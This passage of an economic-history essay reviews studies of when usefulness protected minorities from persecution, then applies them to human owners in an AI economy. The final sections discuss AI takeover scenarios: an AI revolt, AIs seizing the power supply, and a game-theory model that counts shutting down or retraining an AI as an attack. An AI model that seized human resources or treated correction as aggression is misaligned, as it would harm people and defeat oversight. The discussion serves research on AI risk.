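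They found that persecution was less likely where the plague was worse. Each additional percentage point of mortality was associated with a 0.9 percentage point lower chance of persecution. A town that lost 20 percent of its people had roughly a 65 percent chance, and one that lost half had about a 38 percent chance. The relationship was curved, with the chance of persecution rising to about 80 percent at 16 percent mortality, then falling to zero near 80 percent mortality.

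Mortality was almost unrelated to a town's size or its access to markets, and before the plague, the towns that would later suffer most had been no less prone to persecution than the rest. This makes it less likely that towns with deadlier plague were tolerant for some other reason, such as busy trade.

Jedwab and colleagues also used two instruments, which are variables that affect mortality but should affect persecution only through mortality. The plague entered Europe through Messina, in Sicily, in October 1347 and was deadliest early on. One instrument was how well connected a town was to Messina, adjusting for how well connected it was overall. The other was how many months the plague took to reach the town. The estimated effects were 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points, both larger than in the simple comparison.

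The second instrument looks doubtful. Towns that fell ill late had a milder plague, but they had also had more time to hear the rumour that Jews were poisoning wells, which spread after torturers at the castle of Chillon, in Switzerland, extracted confessions from Jews in September 1348. The rumour alone could have made late towns more violent. Towns near Messina fell ill early, so the first instrument may have some of the same weakness. When Jedwab and colleagues allowed for whether the plague came before or after September 1348, the effect in the simple comparison fell from 0.9 to 0.7 points. It fell to 0.5 in three of the four versions that also allowed for distance from the places or movements that might have spread the hatred. An estimate of the protective effect at about half the headline size seems safer.

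Something other than usefulness could still explain why badly hit towns persecuted Jews less. Perhaps people there saw Jews dying too and stopped believing the rumour that Jews had caused the plague. Pope Clement VI made this argument in a letter in September 1348. Jedwab and colleagues reply that 42 of the 58 persecutions came after the letter, and that people who have settled on a culprit resist contrary evidence. This reply is not very strong, because it shows only that the letter had little effect, and people could have learned more from the deaths in their own street.

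Devastated towns may also have had too few healthy people to organise an attack, but pogroms needed little organisation, and the result holds among the 101 towns that lost less than half their people. There were probably still Jews left to attack, since the average community had 1,060 members in the 30 towns with population figures.

Finally, the Black Death killed so many people that workers in any trade may have become more valuable. That effect should have been strongest in small towns, where each death removed a larger share of the workforce. But Jedwab and colleagues found that higher mortality protected Jews most in the largest towns, which suggests that Jews' particular services mattered, not only their value as additional workers.

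### Towns where Jews lent money

The best test of whether usefulness protected Jews should be whether they were safer in towns where they did more for the economy. Jedwab and colleagues identified 51 towns where Jews lent money. In these towns, each additional percentage point of plague mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in other towns. The researchers take this as evidence that lenders became more valuable as the plague got worse.

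In the same estimates, however, lending towns were 60 percentage points more likely than other towns to persecute Jews at zero mortality. Combining this starting gap with the previous figure gives the difference at any level of mortality. The table does this for lending and for several signs that a town was a centre of trade or of Jewish settlement. The figures are rounded, and the starting gaps for the largest towns and for crossroads could be due to chance.

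| Kind of town | Extra risk at zero mortality (points) | Further change for each point of mortality | Extra risk at 40 percent mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews lent money | +60 | −0.8 | +28 |
| Many other Jewish communities nearby | +59 | −1.0 | +19 |
| Best access to markets | +45 | −1.0 | +5 |
| Largest populations in 1300 | +43 | −1.3 | −9 |
| Crossing of medieval trade routes | +28 | −0.9 | −8 |

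Average mortality in the sample was 39 percent. At that level, Jews were in more danger in lending towns than elsewhere, and they were safer in lending towns only where about three quarters of the population had died. These figures do not support the simple claim that Jews were safer where they lent money. They also don't prove that lending itself put Jews in danger, because lending towns may have been in regions where hatred of Jews was already stronger.

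Debt is one likely reason, since people who owed money could gain from an attack that hurt the town. Farmers in this period often borrowed in spring to buy seed and food, and repaid around October. Higher mortality gave Jews almost no extra protection in towns that the plague first reached in April, May or October. Jedwab and colleagues think debtors may have wanted to escape their loans. Easter, when preachers blamed Jews for the death of Jesus, also fell in April, so the spring result has another possible explanation.

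The evidence on replaceability is also mixed. In theory, Jewish lenders should have been in more danger close to Christian financial centres such as Florence, Genoa and Venice, because Christian bankers could take over their business. Jedwab and colleagues report that higher plague mortality gave Jews no extra protection there, and take this as support for the theory. But their estimates imply that practically no town near these centres persecuted its Jews, so higher mortality could not have lowered the risk much further. Jews who were easy to replace seem to have been safer than most, whatever the reason.

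Some of the other comparisons are persuasive taken together. The protective effect of mortality disappeared close to Chillon, along the Rhine, and near places where Christians had earlier massacred Jews or accused them of ritual murder. Hatred could cancel whatever restraint usefulness provided. Any single result is unreliable on its own, because Jedwab and colleagues report 38 such comparisons in their two main sets, so a few would look significant by chance, and many rest on about a dozen towns.

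Jedwab and colleagues also followed 1,869 towns from 1100 to 1850. Towns with a Jewish community grew about 32 percent faster over roughly a century, and those that persecuted Jews during the Black Death afterwards grew about 21 percent more slowly than otherwise expected. If these figures are roughly right, many towns hurt their own growth by persecuting Jews. However, Jews may have settled in places that were going to grow anyway, and the researchers do not claim cause and effect here.

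### What a comparison of towns leaves out

Nobody recorded how much each town valued or hated its Jews while the plague was there. "We only observe actions", Jedwab and colleagues write, so they infer the reasons from the actions. The motives behind the riots Jha studied have to be inferred in the same way. The theory predicts less violence where minorities were useful, but the same pattern would appear if tolerant places attracted useful people, or if trade made people used to strangers and nobody was weighing a minority's usefulness.

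Both studies also look only at places where the minority still lived. The Black Death sample leaves out England, which had expelled its Jews in 1290, and any other place where a ruler had already expelled them, so it can't show how often usefulness had failed to protect Jews before 1347. Jha's study of ports has a similar gap, since Hindus or Muslims who had left after earlier violence would not appear in its data on later riots.

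For particular rulers, documents are better evidence than statistics, although rulers had reasons to present themselves well. An eleventh-century bishop of Speyer, in Germany, wrote that bringing Jews to the town would add to its glory a thousandfold. After the plague, King Pedro of Aragon barred creditors from suing Jews or collecting debts from them for a year, to restore the Jewish communities' finances. In Regensburg, where Jews lent to princes and merchants on a large scale, the Jewish community survived the persecutions and the city prospered by taking in rich refugees.

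Strasbourg is harder to interpret. Its Jews were important as merchants and lenders, and the city council at first protected them, arguing that nobody should kill them on hearsay. The councillors may have wanted to preserve the city's access to credit, feared that a riot against Jews would turn against the council, or meant what they said about evidence. Artisans, nobles and guild members who saw the Jews as competitors turned against the council. After its overthrow, one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community.

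## When did usefulness fail to protect them?

Strasbourg's Jews were as useful to the city after the change of government as before it, but people who saw them as competitors now ran the council. In other places the group became less useful, because others took over its work or because a crisis broke the relationships its services depended on. Some rulers also drove out or killed people whose work they knew to be valuable. A useful group's safety depended a great deal on whether the people who would be harmed by losing it were also the people deciding what happened to it.

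### Other people learn to do the work

Moneylending had become the main occupation of Jews in German towns, largely because the Church restricted Christians from lending at interest. Martin Luther's break with Rome in 1517 divided Germany into Protestant and Catholic areas. Luther condemned interest in his pamphlets but accepted it in practice, and the Protestant emphasis on schooling gave more Christians the skills that lending required. Catholic teaching hardened, and the catechism of the Council of Trent compared usury to murder. Jewish lenders therefore faced new Christian competitors in Protestant areas but kept their niche in Catholic ones.

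Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, used this split to test whether a minority is in more danger once the majority can do its work. They recorded whether anyone killed or expelled Jews in each of 1,298 German cities, for each century from 1300 to 1700. Because rulers chose the religion of their territories, they classed each city by its ruler's religion in 1546.

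Protestant and Catholic cities might always have differed, so Becker and Pascali compared how much each group changed after 1517. The chance of a killing or expulsion in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones, a large shift given that the average chance was 13 percent. The two groups had not been drifting apart before the Reformation.

The shift towards Protestant violence is linked to moneylending because it appears only in the roughly one quarter of cities where Jews are known to have lent money before 1500. It is largest in trading cities, where credit mattered most. Among cities that had Jewish lenders and lived mainly by trade, the share with a killing or expulsion rose from about 30 percent to 40 percent where the ruler became Protestant, and fell from about 40 percent to 10 percent where the ruler stayed Catholic.

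Most of that gap comes from Catholic cities becoming safer. Violence against Jews declined throughout the period, and Becker and Pascali suggest that the growing value of banking may be one reason. If so, the growth of credit protected Jews who kept their niche in banking but not those who lost it.

Luther's hatred of Jews is a rival explanation. Late in life he wrote a pamphlet urging princes to burn synagogues, confiscate Jews' money and expel them. But the pamphlet called for expelling all Jews, whatever their work, so it doesn't easily explain why the change was confined to cities with a history of Jewish lending. The change was also at least as strong under Calvinist rulers as under Lutheran ones, although Calvin wrote little about the Jews of his day and was more tolerant of interest. This evidence weakens the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the difference between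 Lutheran and Calvinist areas is rarely statistically significant, and Luther's attacks on usury may have appealed most to people who owed money to Jews.

Lending cities had also been more violent before the Reformation, as they were in the Black Death study. Becker and Pascali attribute this to their larger size, larger Jewish communities and fuller records. Chroniclers wrote more about Jews when something terrible happened to them, so a town with a massacre is also more likely to have left evidence of lending. To avoid this bias, they predicted Jewish lending from the number of trade-related industries in each city, taken from a separate source. The extra shift in lending cities was then 53 percentage points, four times the simple estimate. A figure that large suggests that trading cities differed in other ways too, so the smaller estimate seems the better guide.

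Competition from Christian lenders meant that a Protestant town could expel its Jewish lenders without losing its credit, so borrowers had less reason to object. Christian lenders also had a reason to want their Jewish competitors gone, because they stood to gain their customers. Idle human owners would not compete with anyone for work, though they might compete for land and energy.

Before the Reformation, rulers expelled Jewish lenders even though nobody could easily replace them. The same ruler often invited them back a few years later because the expulsion had proved expensive, but by then they had already lost their homes.

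### England, 1290

English kings had given themselves a financial stake in Jewish lending. In March 1190 a mob led by indebted landowners attacked the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of what the landowners owed. Richard I's government responded by setting up registries. A chest in each major town held a copy of every loan, and two Christians and two Jews kept the keys. The Exchequer of the Jewry, which ran the system, enforced repayment. Its records also showed what each lender was owed, which made the lenders easy to tax.

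*The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) describes the Exchequer as an imperfect way for a king to commit to not robbing his Jewish lenders. It gave the king an interest in their prosperity, but he could still demand as much as he liked in an emergency. In the 1230s the usual demand was £3,000, with several years to pay. Henry III, short of money for his wars, assessed the Jewish community at more than £13,000 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244. England had at most about 5,000 Jews, so at the wages of 1300 the 1244 demand equalled about 480 days of a farm labourer's pay per person.

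To pay the king's taxes, Jewish lenders had to call in loans early or sell them at a discount. Courtiers bought the loans and took the debtors' land. By the 1250s Henry III had ruined several of the richest lenders, and the community could no longer pay much. His demands had used up most of its value to him and made smaller landowners hate it. As a reviewer of *England's Jewish Solution* points out in Reviews in History, taxing the Jews was in effect a way of taxing Christians. During the civil war of 1264 to 1267, rebels massacred Jews in London and other towns and broke open the chests that held the loan records. The rebel leader, Simon de Montfort, cancelled debts to win support.

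Economists have partly attributed the collapse to the arrival of other lenders. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, compares the yearly taxes a king could collect on lending with what he could seize. New lenders reduce those taxes because borrowers can go elsewhere, which makes seizure more attractive. Italian bankers began lending in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century, and Henry's ruinous taxes started in 1239 or 1240. The dates fit, but Barzel admits that the evidence is spotty, and he could not measure how badly the king wanted money at a given time.

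Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, treats the relationship as a self-enforcing agreement, which lasts only while each side gains more by continuing it than by ending it. According to Veitch's figures, English Jews had at most £6,000 in total by 1274, while Italian merchants were buying more than £23,000 worth of English wool in a typical year.

Koyama doubts that the Italians directly replaced Jewish lenders, because the Italians lent to a tiny elite, while the Jews had lent to knights and townspeople. Edward I, Henry's son, owed Jewish lenders nothing, so he did not expel the Jews to escape his own debts. When he expelled them in 1290, he took over loans worth £20,000 but never collected most of them, and he gave the Jews' houses to his supporters. Koyama reckons that the community was still worth more to him than what he gained by seizing its property.

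Koyama's explanation is that Edward expelled the Jews in exchange for a tax from Parliament. The knights in Parliament had petitioned against Jewish lending since 1268. In 1275 Edward agreed to ban it and received a tax on wool exports in return. The ban did not work well, because most other trades remained closed to Jews and many went on lending. They could not change trades the way Muslims in the old Indian ports did when they moved from ocean trade into shopkeeping. In 1289 Edward came home owing £110,000 to the Riccardi, a firm of Italian bankers. Parliament granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received. Edward was known for breaking promises once he had the money. Expelling the Jews convinced Parliament that he would not revive the Exchequer of the Jewry, which he could have done at any time while there were Jews to tax.

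In 1290 Parliament granted Edward I a tax of £116,346 in return for expelling the Jews from England, far more than the community could have matched. Historians have estimated that kings took about £3,000 a year from the Jews in the late twelfth century, when they were much richer. Even if they could still have paid that in 1290, Edward would have needed a discount rate below about 2.6 percent to prefer it to the tax, and Italian bankers charged him at least 14 percent. This calculation attributes the whole tax to the expulsion, though Parliament might have granted part of it anyway. Unlike the merchants' example, the expulsion shows that a third party can pay a ruler to get rid of a useful group. The group then has to be worth more to the ruler than the bribe as well as the loot.

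The University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* and the National Archives' *Jews in England 1290* also say that Edward expelled the Jews in return for a tax. Ovrut, in *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews*, likewise calls the expulsion the conscious act of a far-sighted government. Historians disagree about how much else was involved. Robin Mundill has argued that Edward's religious feelings deepened after an illness in 1287. Sophia Menache stresses the spread of stories that Jews murdered Christian children, and Kenneth Stow stresses the belief that a Christian king had a duty to keep his realm pure. Mundill (2009), in *Interpreting the English Expulsion*, thinks the question will always be open to debate.

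Koyama replies that hatred of Jews was much older than 1290 and so cannot explain why the expulsion came then. He adds that a king who wanted Jews gone would have let them leave. In 1254 Elias of London asked Henry III to let the community go, even without its houses and goods, and Henry refused. When Elias escaped with his loan documents, the king prosecuted him for stealing royal property. This is good evidence about Henry but weak evidence about the beliefs of his son 36 years later. The episode also shows that English Jews lacked the outside option that Jha considers essential. If they had been free to go, the king could not have taxed them so heavily without losing them.

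Margolis argues in *Evidence that the Majority of Medieval English Jews were not Moneylenders* that only a handful of Jews lent professionally and that the rest could not have done so. Edward I expelled all of England's Jews, two to three thousand people according to Katznelson (2005) in *To Give Counsel and to Consent*. If Margolis is right, most of them had never had the kind of usefulness that was supposed to protect them. Hostility to lending also endangered the Christian lenders who replaced Jewish ones. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin, 2015) describes how, from the middle of the thirteenth century, rulers across western Europe repeatedly ordered the expulsion of foreign moneylenders, who were mostly Christians from northern Italy.

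The people who decided on the expulsion in 1290 did not bear much of the loss. Edward gave up a source of income that he and his father had nearly exhausted, and Parliament paid him for it. Many knights were glad to see their creditors go. The loss fell on future borrowers and on the taxpayers who had to pay the £116,346, and most of these people had little or no say in the decision.

### When nobody can count on next year

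Jews in the Russian Empire still had their economic role when the worst pogroms began. Most lived in the Pale of Settlement, a large western region to which the law confined them. In 1897 they were about 11 percent of its population. Seven in ten workers there were peasants, but the law kept Jews out of farming in most areas. Jews made up 92 percent of the grain traders and 37 percent of the moneylenders.

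*Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) divides the Pale into 576 squares and records where pogroms happened in each year from 1800 to 1927. The average chance of a pogrom in a square was 0.5 percent a year, but most pogroms came in three waves, starting in 1881, 1903 and 1917. They varied widely in scale. At Balta in 1882, two people died and rioters looted about 1,200 houses and shops, while in Proskurov in 1919 the attackers killed as many as 1,700 people.

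Economic hardship led to pogroms in the Russian Empire only when it coincided with political turmoil, such as the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 or the revolution of 1905. During turmoil, a local crop failure raised the yearly chance of a pogrom by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8 points. The famine of 1891 was the empire's largest, but it came in politically quiet years and no wave of violence followed.

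The risk behind these averages varied widely from place to place. When a crop failed locally during turmoil and grain prices were high everywhere, the estimated chance of a pogrom was 12.5 percent in a square where Jews did all the moneylending and grain trading. It was zero where there were no Jewish moneylenders and Jews had the smallest share of the grain trade anywhere in the Pale. The same shocks did not lead to pogroms where Jews mostly traded in other goods or worked at crafts.

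Grosfeld and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people dealt with debt. When a harvest failed and a peasant could not repay a loan, the lender in calm times usually postponed or forgave the debt, since both expected to do business for years. Jewish lenders in effect insured peasants against bad harvests, and grain traders who sold on credit did the same for townspeople.

In an invented example, a peasant owes a lender 100, and the lender could recover 60 now by forcing the sale of the peasant's animals. If the lender waits and the peasant is still there and solvent next year, the lender gets the full 100 and later business worth another 20. When the chance of that is 90 percent, waiting is worth 108, so the lender waits. Then assassins kill the tsar, and peasants expect the new one to bring back serfdom. If the chance that the peasant can repay next year falls to 40 percent, waiting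 is worth only 48, and the lender does better to demand the money now and recover 60. The peasant cannot pay and turns to violence, perhaps before the demand comes, because peasants can foresee it too.

In the merchants' example, a crisis only made the robbers value future gains less, but here it also stopped the lending. Peasants had little reason to spare a lender for the sake of future credit, because neither side expected any.

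The evidence for this account mostly rules out other explanations. If people had simply wanted someone to blame, Jewish tailors and cobblers should have been in as much danger as lenders. If they had wanted loot, they should have attacked Jewish dealers in other goods, who were apparently no poorer than the lenders. The police had not collapsed in the first two waves, when the state could punish rioters and mostly did, and theft and murder did not rise with the pogroms. Grosfeld and colleagues also measured older hatred of Jews by where violence had occurred before 1800 and where antisemitic books had been published. After the researchers accounted for the general division of work between Jews and others, they found that Jews were no more likely to dominate lending or the grain trade in the more hostile places.

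This evidence is somewhat uncertain because the occupation figures come from 1897, after the first wave of pogroms, which may already have changed who did what. A more serious problem is that the pattern would look nearly the same if debtors had used the turmoil to wipe out their debts, whether or not lenders had demanded repayment. The landowners at York in 1190 seem to have done this. Under either explanation, lenders were in danger because other people needed credit.

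Unlike the knights in Parliament, the rioters in the Pale bore part of the loss, since they would need loans and grain merchants again. But that loss was uncertain, would come later, and was spread over the whole district, while each rioter could get rid of a debt immediately. Nobody who cared about credit across the district could decide for the crowd.

### Paying the price knowingly

The Moriscos were descendants of Spanish Muslims whom the crown had forced to become Christians in the sixteenth century. In 1609 King Philip III ordered their expulsion, beginning with the kingdom of Valencia, where they were about a third of the population. By 1614 some 300,000 had left Spain. Many were tenants of nobles, who knew what their departure would cost and protested. The king's advisers regarded the Moriscos as secret Muslims who might help Spain's enemies.

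The government expected a loss from expelling the Moriscos. Its order for Valencia allowed six in every hundred Morisco households to stay to look after the sugar mills, rice crop and irrigation channels and to teach the new settlers, but almost none stayed.

Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck measured the damage from the Moriscos' expulsion in *Economic Dynamics in the Malthusian Era* (2016), using church tithes, which were a share of the harvest. Total output fell sharply in the districts where Moriscos had lived, and the population recovered so slowly that the effects were still visible in the late eighteenth century. But output fell by less than population, so output per person was higher there for generations. The loss therefore fell mainly on those who took a share of total output, such as landlords and the Church, and on the Moriscos themselves. The Christians who moved onto the empty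 land may have done rather well.

The landlords had the most to lose, but they could not stop the king from expelling the Moriscos. He gave the landlords the Moriscos' land and houses, and the crown later cut the interest on the landlords' debts, which shifted some of the loss to their creditors. Buying off the people who depend on a group is often cheaper than replacing the group's work, and it leaves the group without its most powerful defenders.

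The Łódź ghetto is the clearest case of rulers destroying people who were working for them. In 1940 the German occupiers of Poland shut about 160,000 Jews into a small part of the city. Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Germans put in charge of the Jewish administration, believed work was the only way to survive. The ghetto's workshops made uniforms and other goods for the German army and private firms, and the German officials who managed the ghetto profited from this work.

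The work did affect who died and when. In 1942 the Germans deported some 70,000 people from the Łódź ghetto to the killing centre at Chełmno. That September they went from house to house taking the sick, the old and children under ten, who could not work. Those who remained were mostly workers, and Łódź became the last large ghetto in occupied Poland, outlasting the others by about a year. Hunger and disease killed more than 40,000 people there. The officials who depended on the workshops wanted to keep them running, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted the ghetto's Jews dead. In the summer of 1944 the SS sent most of the remaining people to Auschwitz, even though the war was going badly and the army was short of supplies.

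The people who stood to lose the uniforms made in the Łódź ghetto could argue for delay, and they won its workers about two more years. But the man who made the decision was not trying to preserve the ghetto's output. The delay would have saved many of the workers if the Soviet army had come sooner, but it reached Łódź in January 1945, five months after the last large deportation.

### How far the premise holds

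Usefulness kept minorities fairly safe in the Indian ports for a long time, and probably in many Catholic towns in Germany. But it never protected a group under every ruler and in every crisis, so relying on it for a lifetime was a considerable risk. It seems to have lowered the yearly chance of disaster, sometimes by half or more, but not to near zero.

In some places usefulness made violence more likely. Political scientists have long argued that majorities resent middlemen as parasites because of the work they do, while economists have stressed that mutual dependence promotes peace. Grosfeld and colleagues think their results reconcile the two views, because dependence kept the peace in ordinary years but middlemen became targets in the worst ones.

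The type of service may also matter. A customer who pays a merchant in cash wants the merchant to return next season, but a borrower may be better off, at least for now, if the lender disappears. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies compares lenders with merchants who sold only for cash, but it would explain why Muslim traders in the ports fared better than Jewish lenders in York or the Pale. Idle human owners would be more like the lenders, because they would hold claims on what others produce, but they would have no new loans to offer.

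Human owners who lost the protection of being useful would therefore lose something valuable but unreliable. They would also lose allies, because useful groups had people on the stronger side who spoke up for them out of self-interest. Richard I was furious about York because he had lost revenue, Valencia's nobles pleaded for their tenants, and even in Łódź some German officials wanted to keep their workers. These efforts often failed, but they sometimes delayed the harm by years. Owners who did no useful work would need allies with some other motive.

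## Would AIs still want human work or services that only humans can give?

A power station keeps generating electricity after someone seizes it, so usefulness can protect human owners only if they also supply something that would stop if they were robbed. That could be ordinary work, a service that buyers specifically want from a human, or something about humans that interests AIs.

### What an owner adds to an asset

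Owners today often choose managers, decide which projects to back, and know things about the business that nobody has written down. Someone who seized a family restaurant would get the ovens but not the owner who cooks. In a fully automated economy, AIs would do the managing, choosing and cooking, so the owner would contribute only the decision to save income instead of spending it. Someone who seized the property could save too, and might spend less.

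Owners who add nothing can still give AIs a reason not to seize their property if they can put up a destructive fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example in which a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40 percent from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. But if AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning, they would expect about 79 percent from a war, and people could hope to keep no more than about 21 percent. If the war also destroyed only 1 percent of resources, that would fall to about 2 percent.

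Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could deter an AI attack with a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if one occurred. Such a system would belong under *F*, the cost of force, because it protects owners through the damage they could do. AIs might also buy the resources they want, since buying avoids the damage of a conflict. But Salib and Goldstein accept that this reason for peace lasts only until the AIs have bought those resources, and argue that human safety then depends on the value of human work.

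### Why a worse worker can still find a job

The economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* describes the common fear that people will become obsolete like horses and survive on welfare paid by the owners of AIs. Smith answers with comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein build on this answer. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because she would lose $500 of legal work by doing the return herself.

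AIs can copy themselves, so they would not run short of time as Alice does, but they might run short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that in an hour one chip can either find 1,000 primes or control a robot that repairs ten server racks, while a person can either find one prime or repair one rack. The chip is better at both jobs, but it finds 100 fewer primes for each rack it repairs. The AI therefore gains by hiring the person to repair racks at any hourly wage worth less than 100 primes, or a tenth of an hour of chip time.

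Salib and Goldstein argue that bargains like this become more valuable as AIs become more capable, because a more capable AI gives up more when it does a menial job. In the example, this is true only if progress is uneven. If the chip became ten times better at finding primes and no better at repairs, an hour of human work would be worth up to 1,000 primes. If it became ten times better at both, the hour would still be worth only 100, even though the AI's total output would have grown tenfold.

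Hiring people also takes effort, because the AI has to describe the job, wait for a slow partner and check the result. If this used 0.02 chip-hours for each rack, the highest wage worth paying would fall from 0.10 chip-hours to 0.08. If it used more than 0.10, the AI would do better to repair the rack itself even if the person worked for nothing. Better robots make this more likely, because they reduce what the AI saves by hiring someone but may do little to reduce the effort of hiring.

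### How low wages could fall

If chips rent for $200 an hour, the person repairing racks could earn up to $20 an hour, but at $2 per chip-hour the limit would be 20 cents. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is consistent with both outcomes. It means that some trade benefits both sides, but not that a worker will earn enough to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that there is no guarantee of enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

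In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would settle if AI could do all valuable work given enough computing power, and computing power kept growing. Even if people specialised in repairing racks, as comparative advantage might seem to imply they should, they would soon be unable to keep up, because the number of racks would grow with the number of chips. Robots would have to repair the rest, so the price of a repair would settle at what it costs a robot to make one. A person who repaired one rack would save the economy a tenth of a chip-hour and earn the value of that tenth.

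In Restrepo's model, the long-run income of the owners of computing power is the same whether or not anyone else works. If every human worker disappeared, total output would fall by the amount of their wages, and nobody else would be poorer, except that a government that taxed those wages would lose the revenue. Restrepo writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. A merchant minority protected itself by providing services that were worth more to its customers than they paid, but Restrepo's workers would be worth only what they cost.

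Restrepo is nevertheless fairly optimistic about the wages themselves, because a small group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce as much per head as people did before. So in an efficient market, workers as a whole should earn at least as much as they used to. He assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. If land or energy is also scarce, the people in the zone have to outbid AIs for it.

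Barnett expects land and energy to become the main constraint in the long run. A standard formula for output shows how this could happen. Suppose output is

*A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour including AIs, *K* is machines and *W* is land. If *L* and *K* both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, output grows about 500-fold. The wage falls by half, and the rent on a field rises about 500-fold. A worker who used to spend 1 percent of a wage on land for food would then need ten times the whole wage. A general improvement in technology wouldn't help with this, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People would need ways to grow food on much less land.

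These exponents are invented. Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years before land became a serious constraint, because AIs would also speed up invention. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. Even then, Barnett adds, people could live well on dividends, public payments or charity. Idle owners would have no wages to lose, and those who owned farmland could feed themselves. But their fields would now bring in 500 times as much rent, so anyone strong enough to take them would have much more reason to do so.

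Whether AIs would still want human work depends on which resource they are short of. If they are short of chips, they give up little by trading with people, who don't need chips to live, but if they are short of energy, people compete with them for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that very capable AIs would solve the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

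### A game in which trade keeps the peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to argue that humans would be safer if the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. In their two-player model, humans and AIs can each attack the other, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently. A company shutting down or retraining its AI counts as an attack, as does an AI revolt. The payoffs are illustrative.

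| What the players do | Without contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| One attacks and the other does not | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each from every trade, for as long as they keep trading |

Without contracts, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked. A contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would survive an attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Each bargain is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 of them, both sides have earned more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking.

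The model includes no discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that adding it would generally just mean more rounds before peace becomes the better choice. But if a payoff loses more than 0.06 percent of its value with each round of waiting, an endless series of 3s is worth less than 5,000, and no number of rounds is enough. If players trade once a day, 0.06 percent a round is about 25 percent a year, so most human investors would be patient enough to prefer peace. If investments returned 100 percent a year, as in Trammell and Patel's example, the series would be worth only about 1,600. Peace would then be the worse choice unless the gains from trade grew with the economy.

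The model may also understate the payoff from peace, since it leaves out the 3,000 that each side got in the first game by being left alone. With that included, trade needs to add only a little over 2,000.

A more serious problem for idle owners is that the game fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000 however long it lasts, while the gains from trade continue. Capital such as a power station also keeps producing income for whoever holds it. Suppose people own capital that yields 100 a year, and the AIs gain 5 a year from trading with them. By seizing the capital, the AIs would gain 100 a year and lose 5, so patience would make seizure more attractive. Patience protected the merchants in the earlier example because their trade was worth more than their warehouses, but the owners' trade would be worth less than their capital.

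Salib and Goldstein consider a simpler reform that would give AIs a right not to be deleted while people keep most of what the AIs produce. They doubt that AIs would trust this promise, because it only transfers value from one side to the other, and the side giving it up would always be tempted to stop. Dividends that AIs pay to owners who give nothing back would also be a pure transfer, so the owners would have the same reason to doubt that the dividends would continue.

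All of this assumes that AIs will keep wanting to hire people. Salib and Goldstein say that legal rights will do little good once humans have no comparative advantage left. An AI that could win easily and had nothing to gain from trade would have no reason not to attack. Even when trade is worthwhile, peace is not certain in the model, because a player who expects an attack does better by attacking too. Assadi's argument from property law, however, does not need humans to have anything to sell.

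Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could help people stay useful by forbidding AIs to get better at the tasks people do best. This could work while human institutions are strong enough to enforce it. But institutions with that much power over AIs could probably protect human property directly, so the rule is most valuable for delaying the moment when people stop being useful.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace, including Jha's study of Indian ports and a randomised experiment in which Israeli voters who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is encouraging because it changed attitudes through ownership rather than work. In both cases, however, the parties were humans of roughly equal ability.

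### What happens to the human share of output

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to show how much the distribution of income depends on whether AI can replace people. Production requires physical capital, such as factories, robots and chips, and instructions, which can come from people or AI. In the model, AI instructions grow much faster than human ones.

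Whether AIs would still want human work depends on ω, which measures how easily AI can replace human thinking. If ω is below zero, AI is a tool that needs people, and if it is above zero, AI can do without them. Suppose human and AI instructions have equal weight in the formula and AI supplies 1,000 times as many as people do. If ω is −1, people receive 99.9 percent of the income that goes to instructions, because theirs are scarce. If ω is 0.5, they receive about 3 percent, and if ω is 1, they receive 0.1 percent.

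In the long run nearly all income goes to physical capital, as Trammell and Patel also expect, because AI software can spread to any machine able to run it, so machines become the scarce input.

Growiec and colleagues find that if people remained necessary for even a small part of essential production, AI would cause a long boom, after which the need for human work would hold back growth and income would return to roughly its old division between workers and owners. Workers would then be hard to do without, so the argument about idle owners depends on whether any essential task stays permanently closed to AIs. The model assumes the answer to that question. It also leaves people's preferences and the structure of markets unspecified, so it can't be used to predict when any of this would happen.

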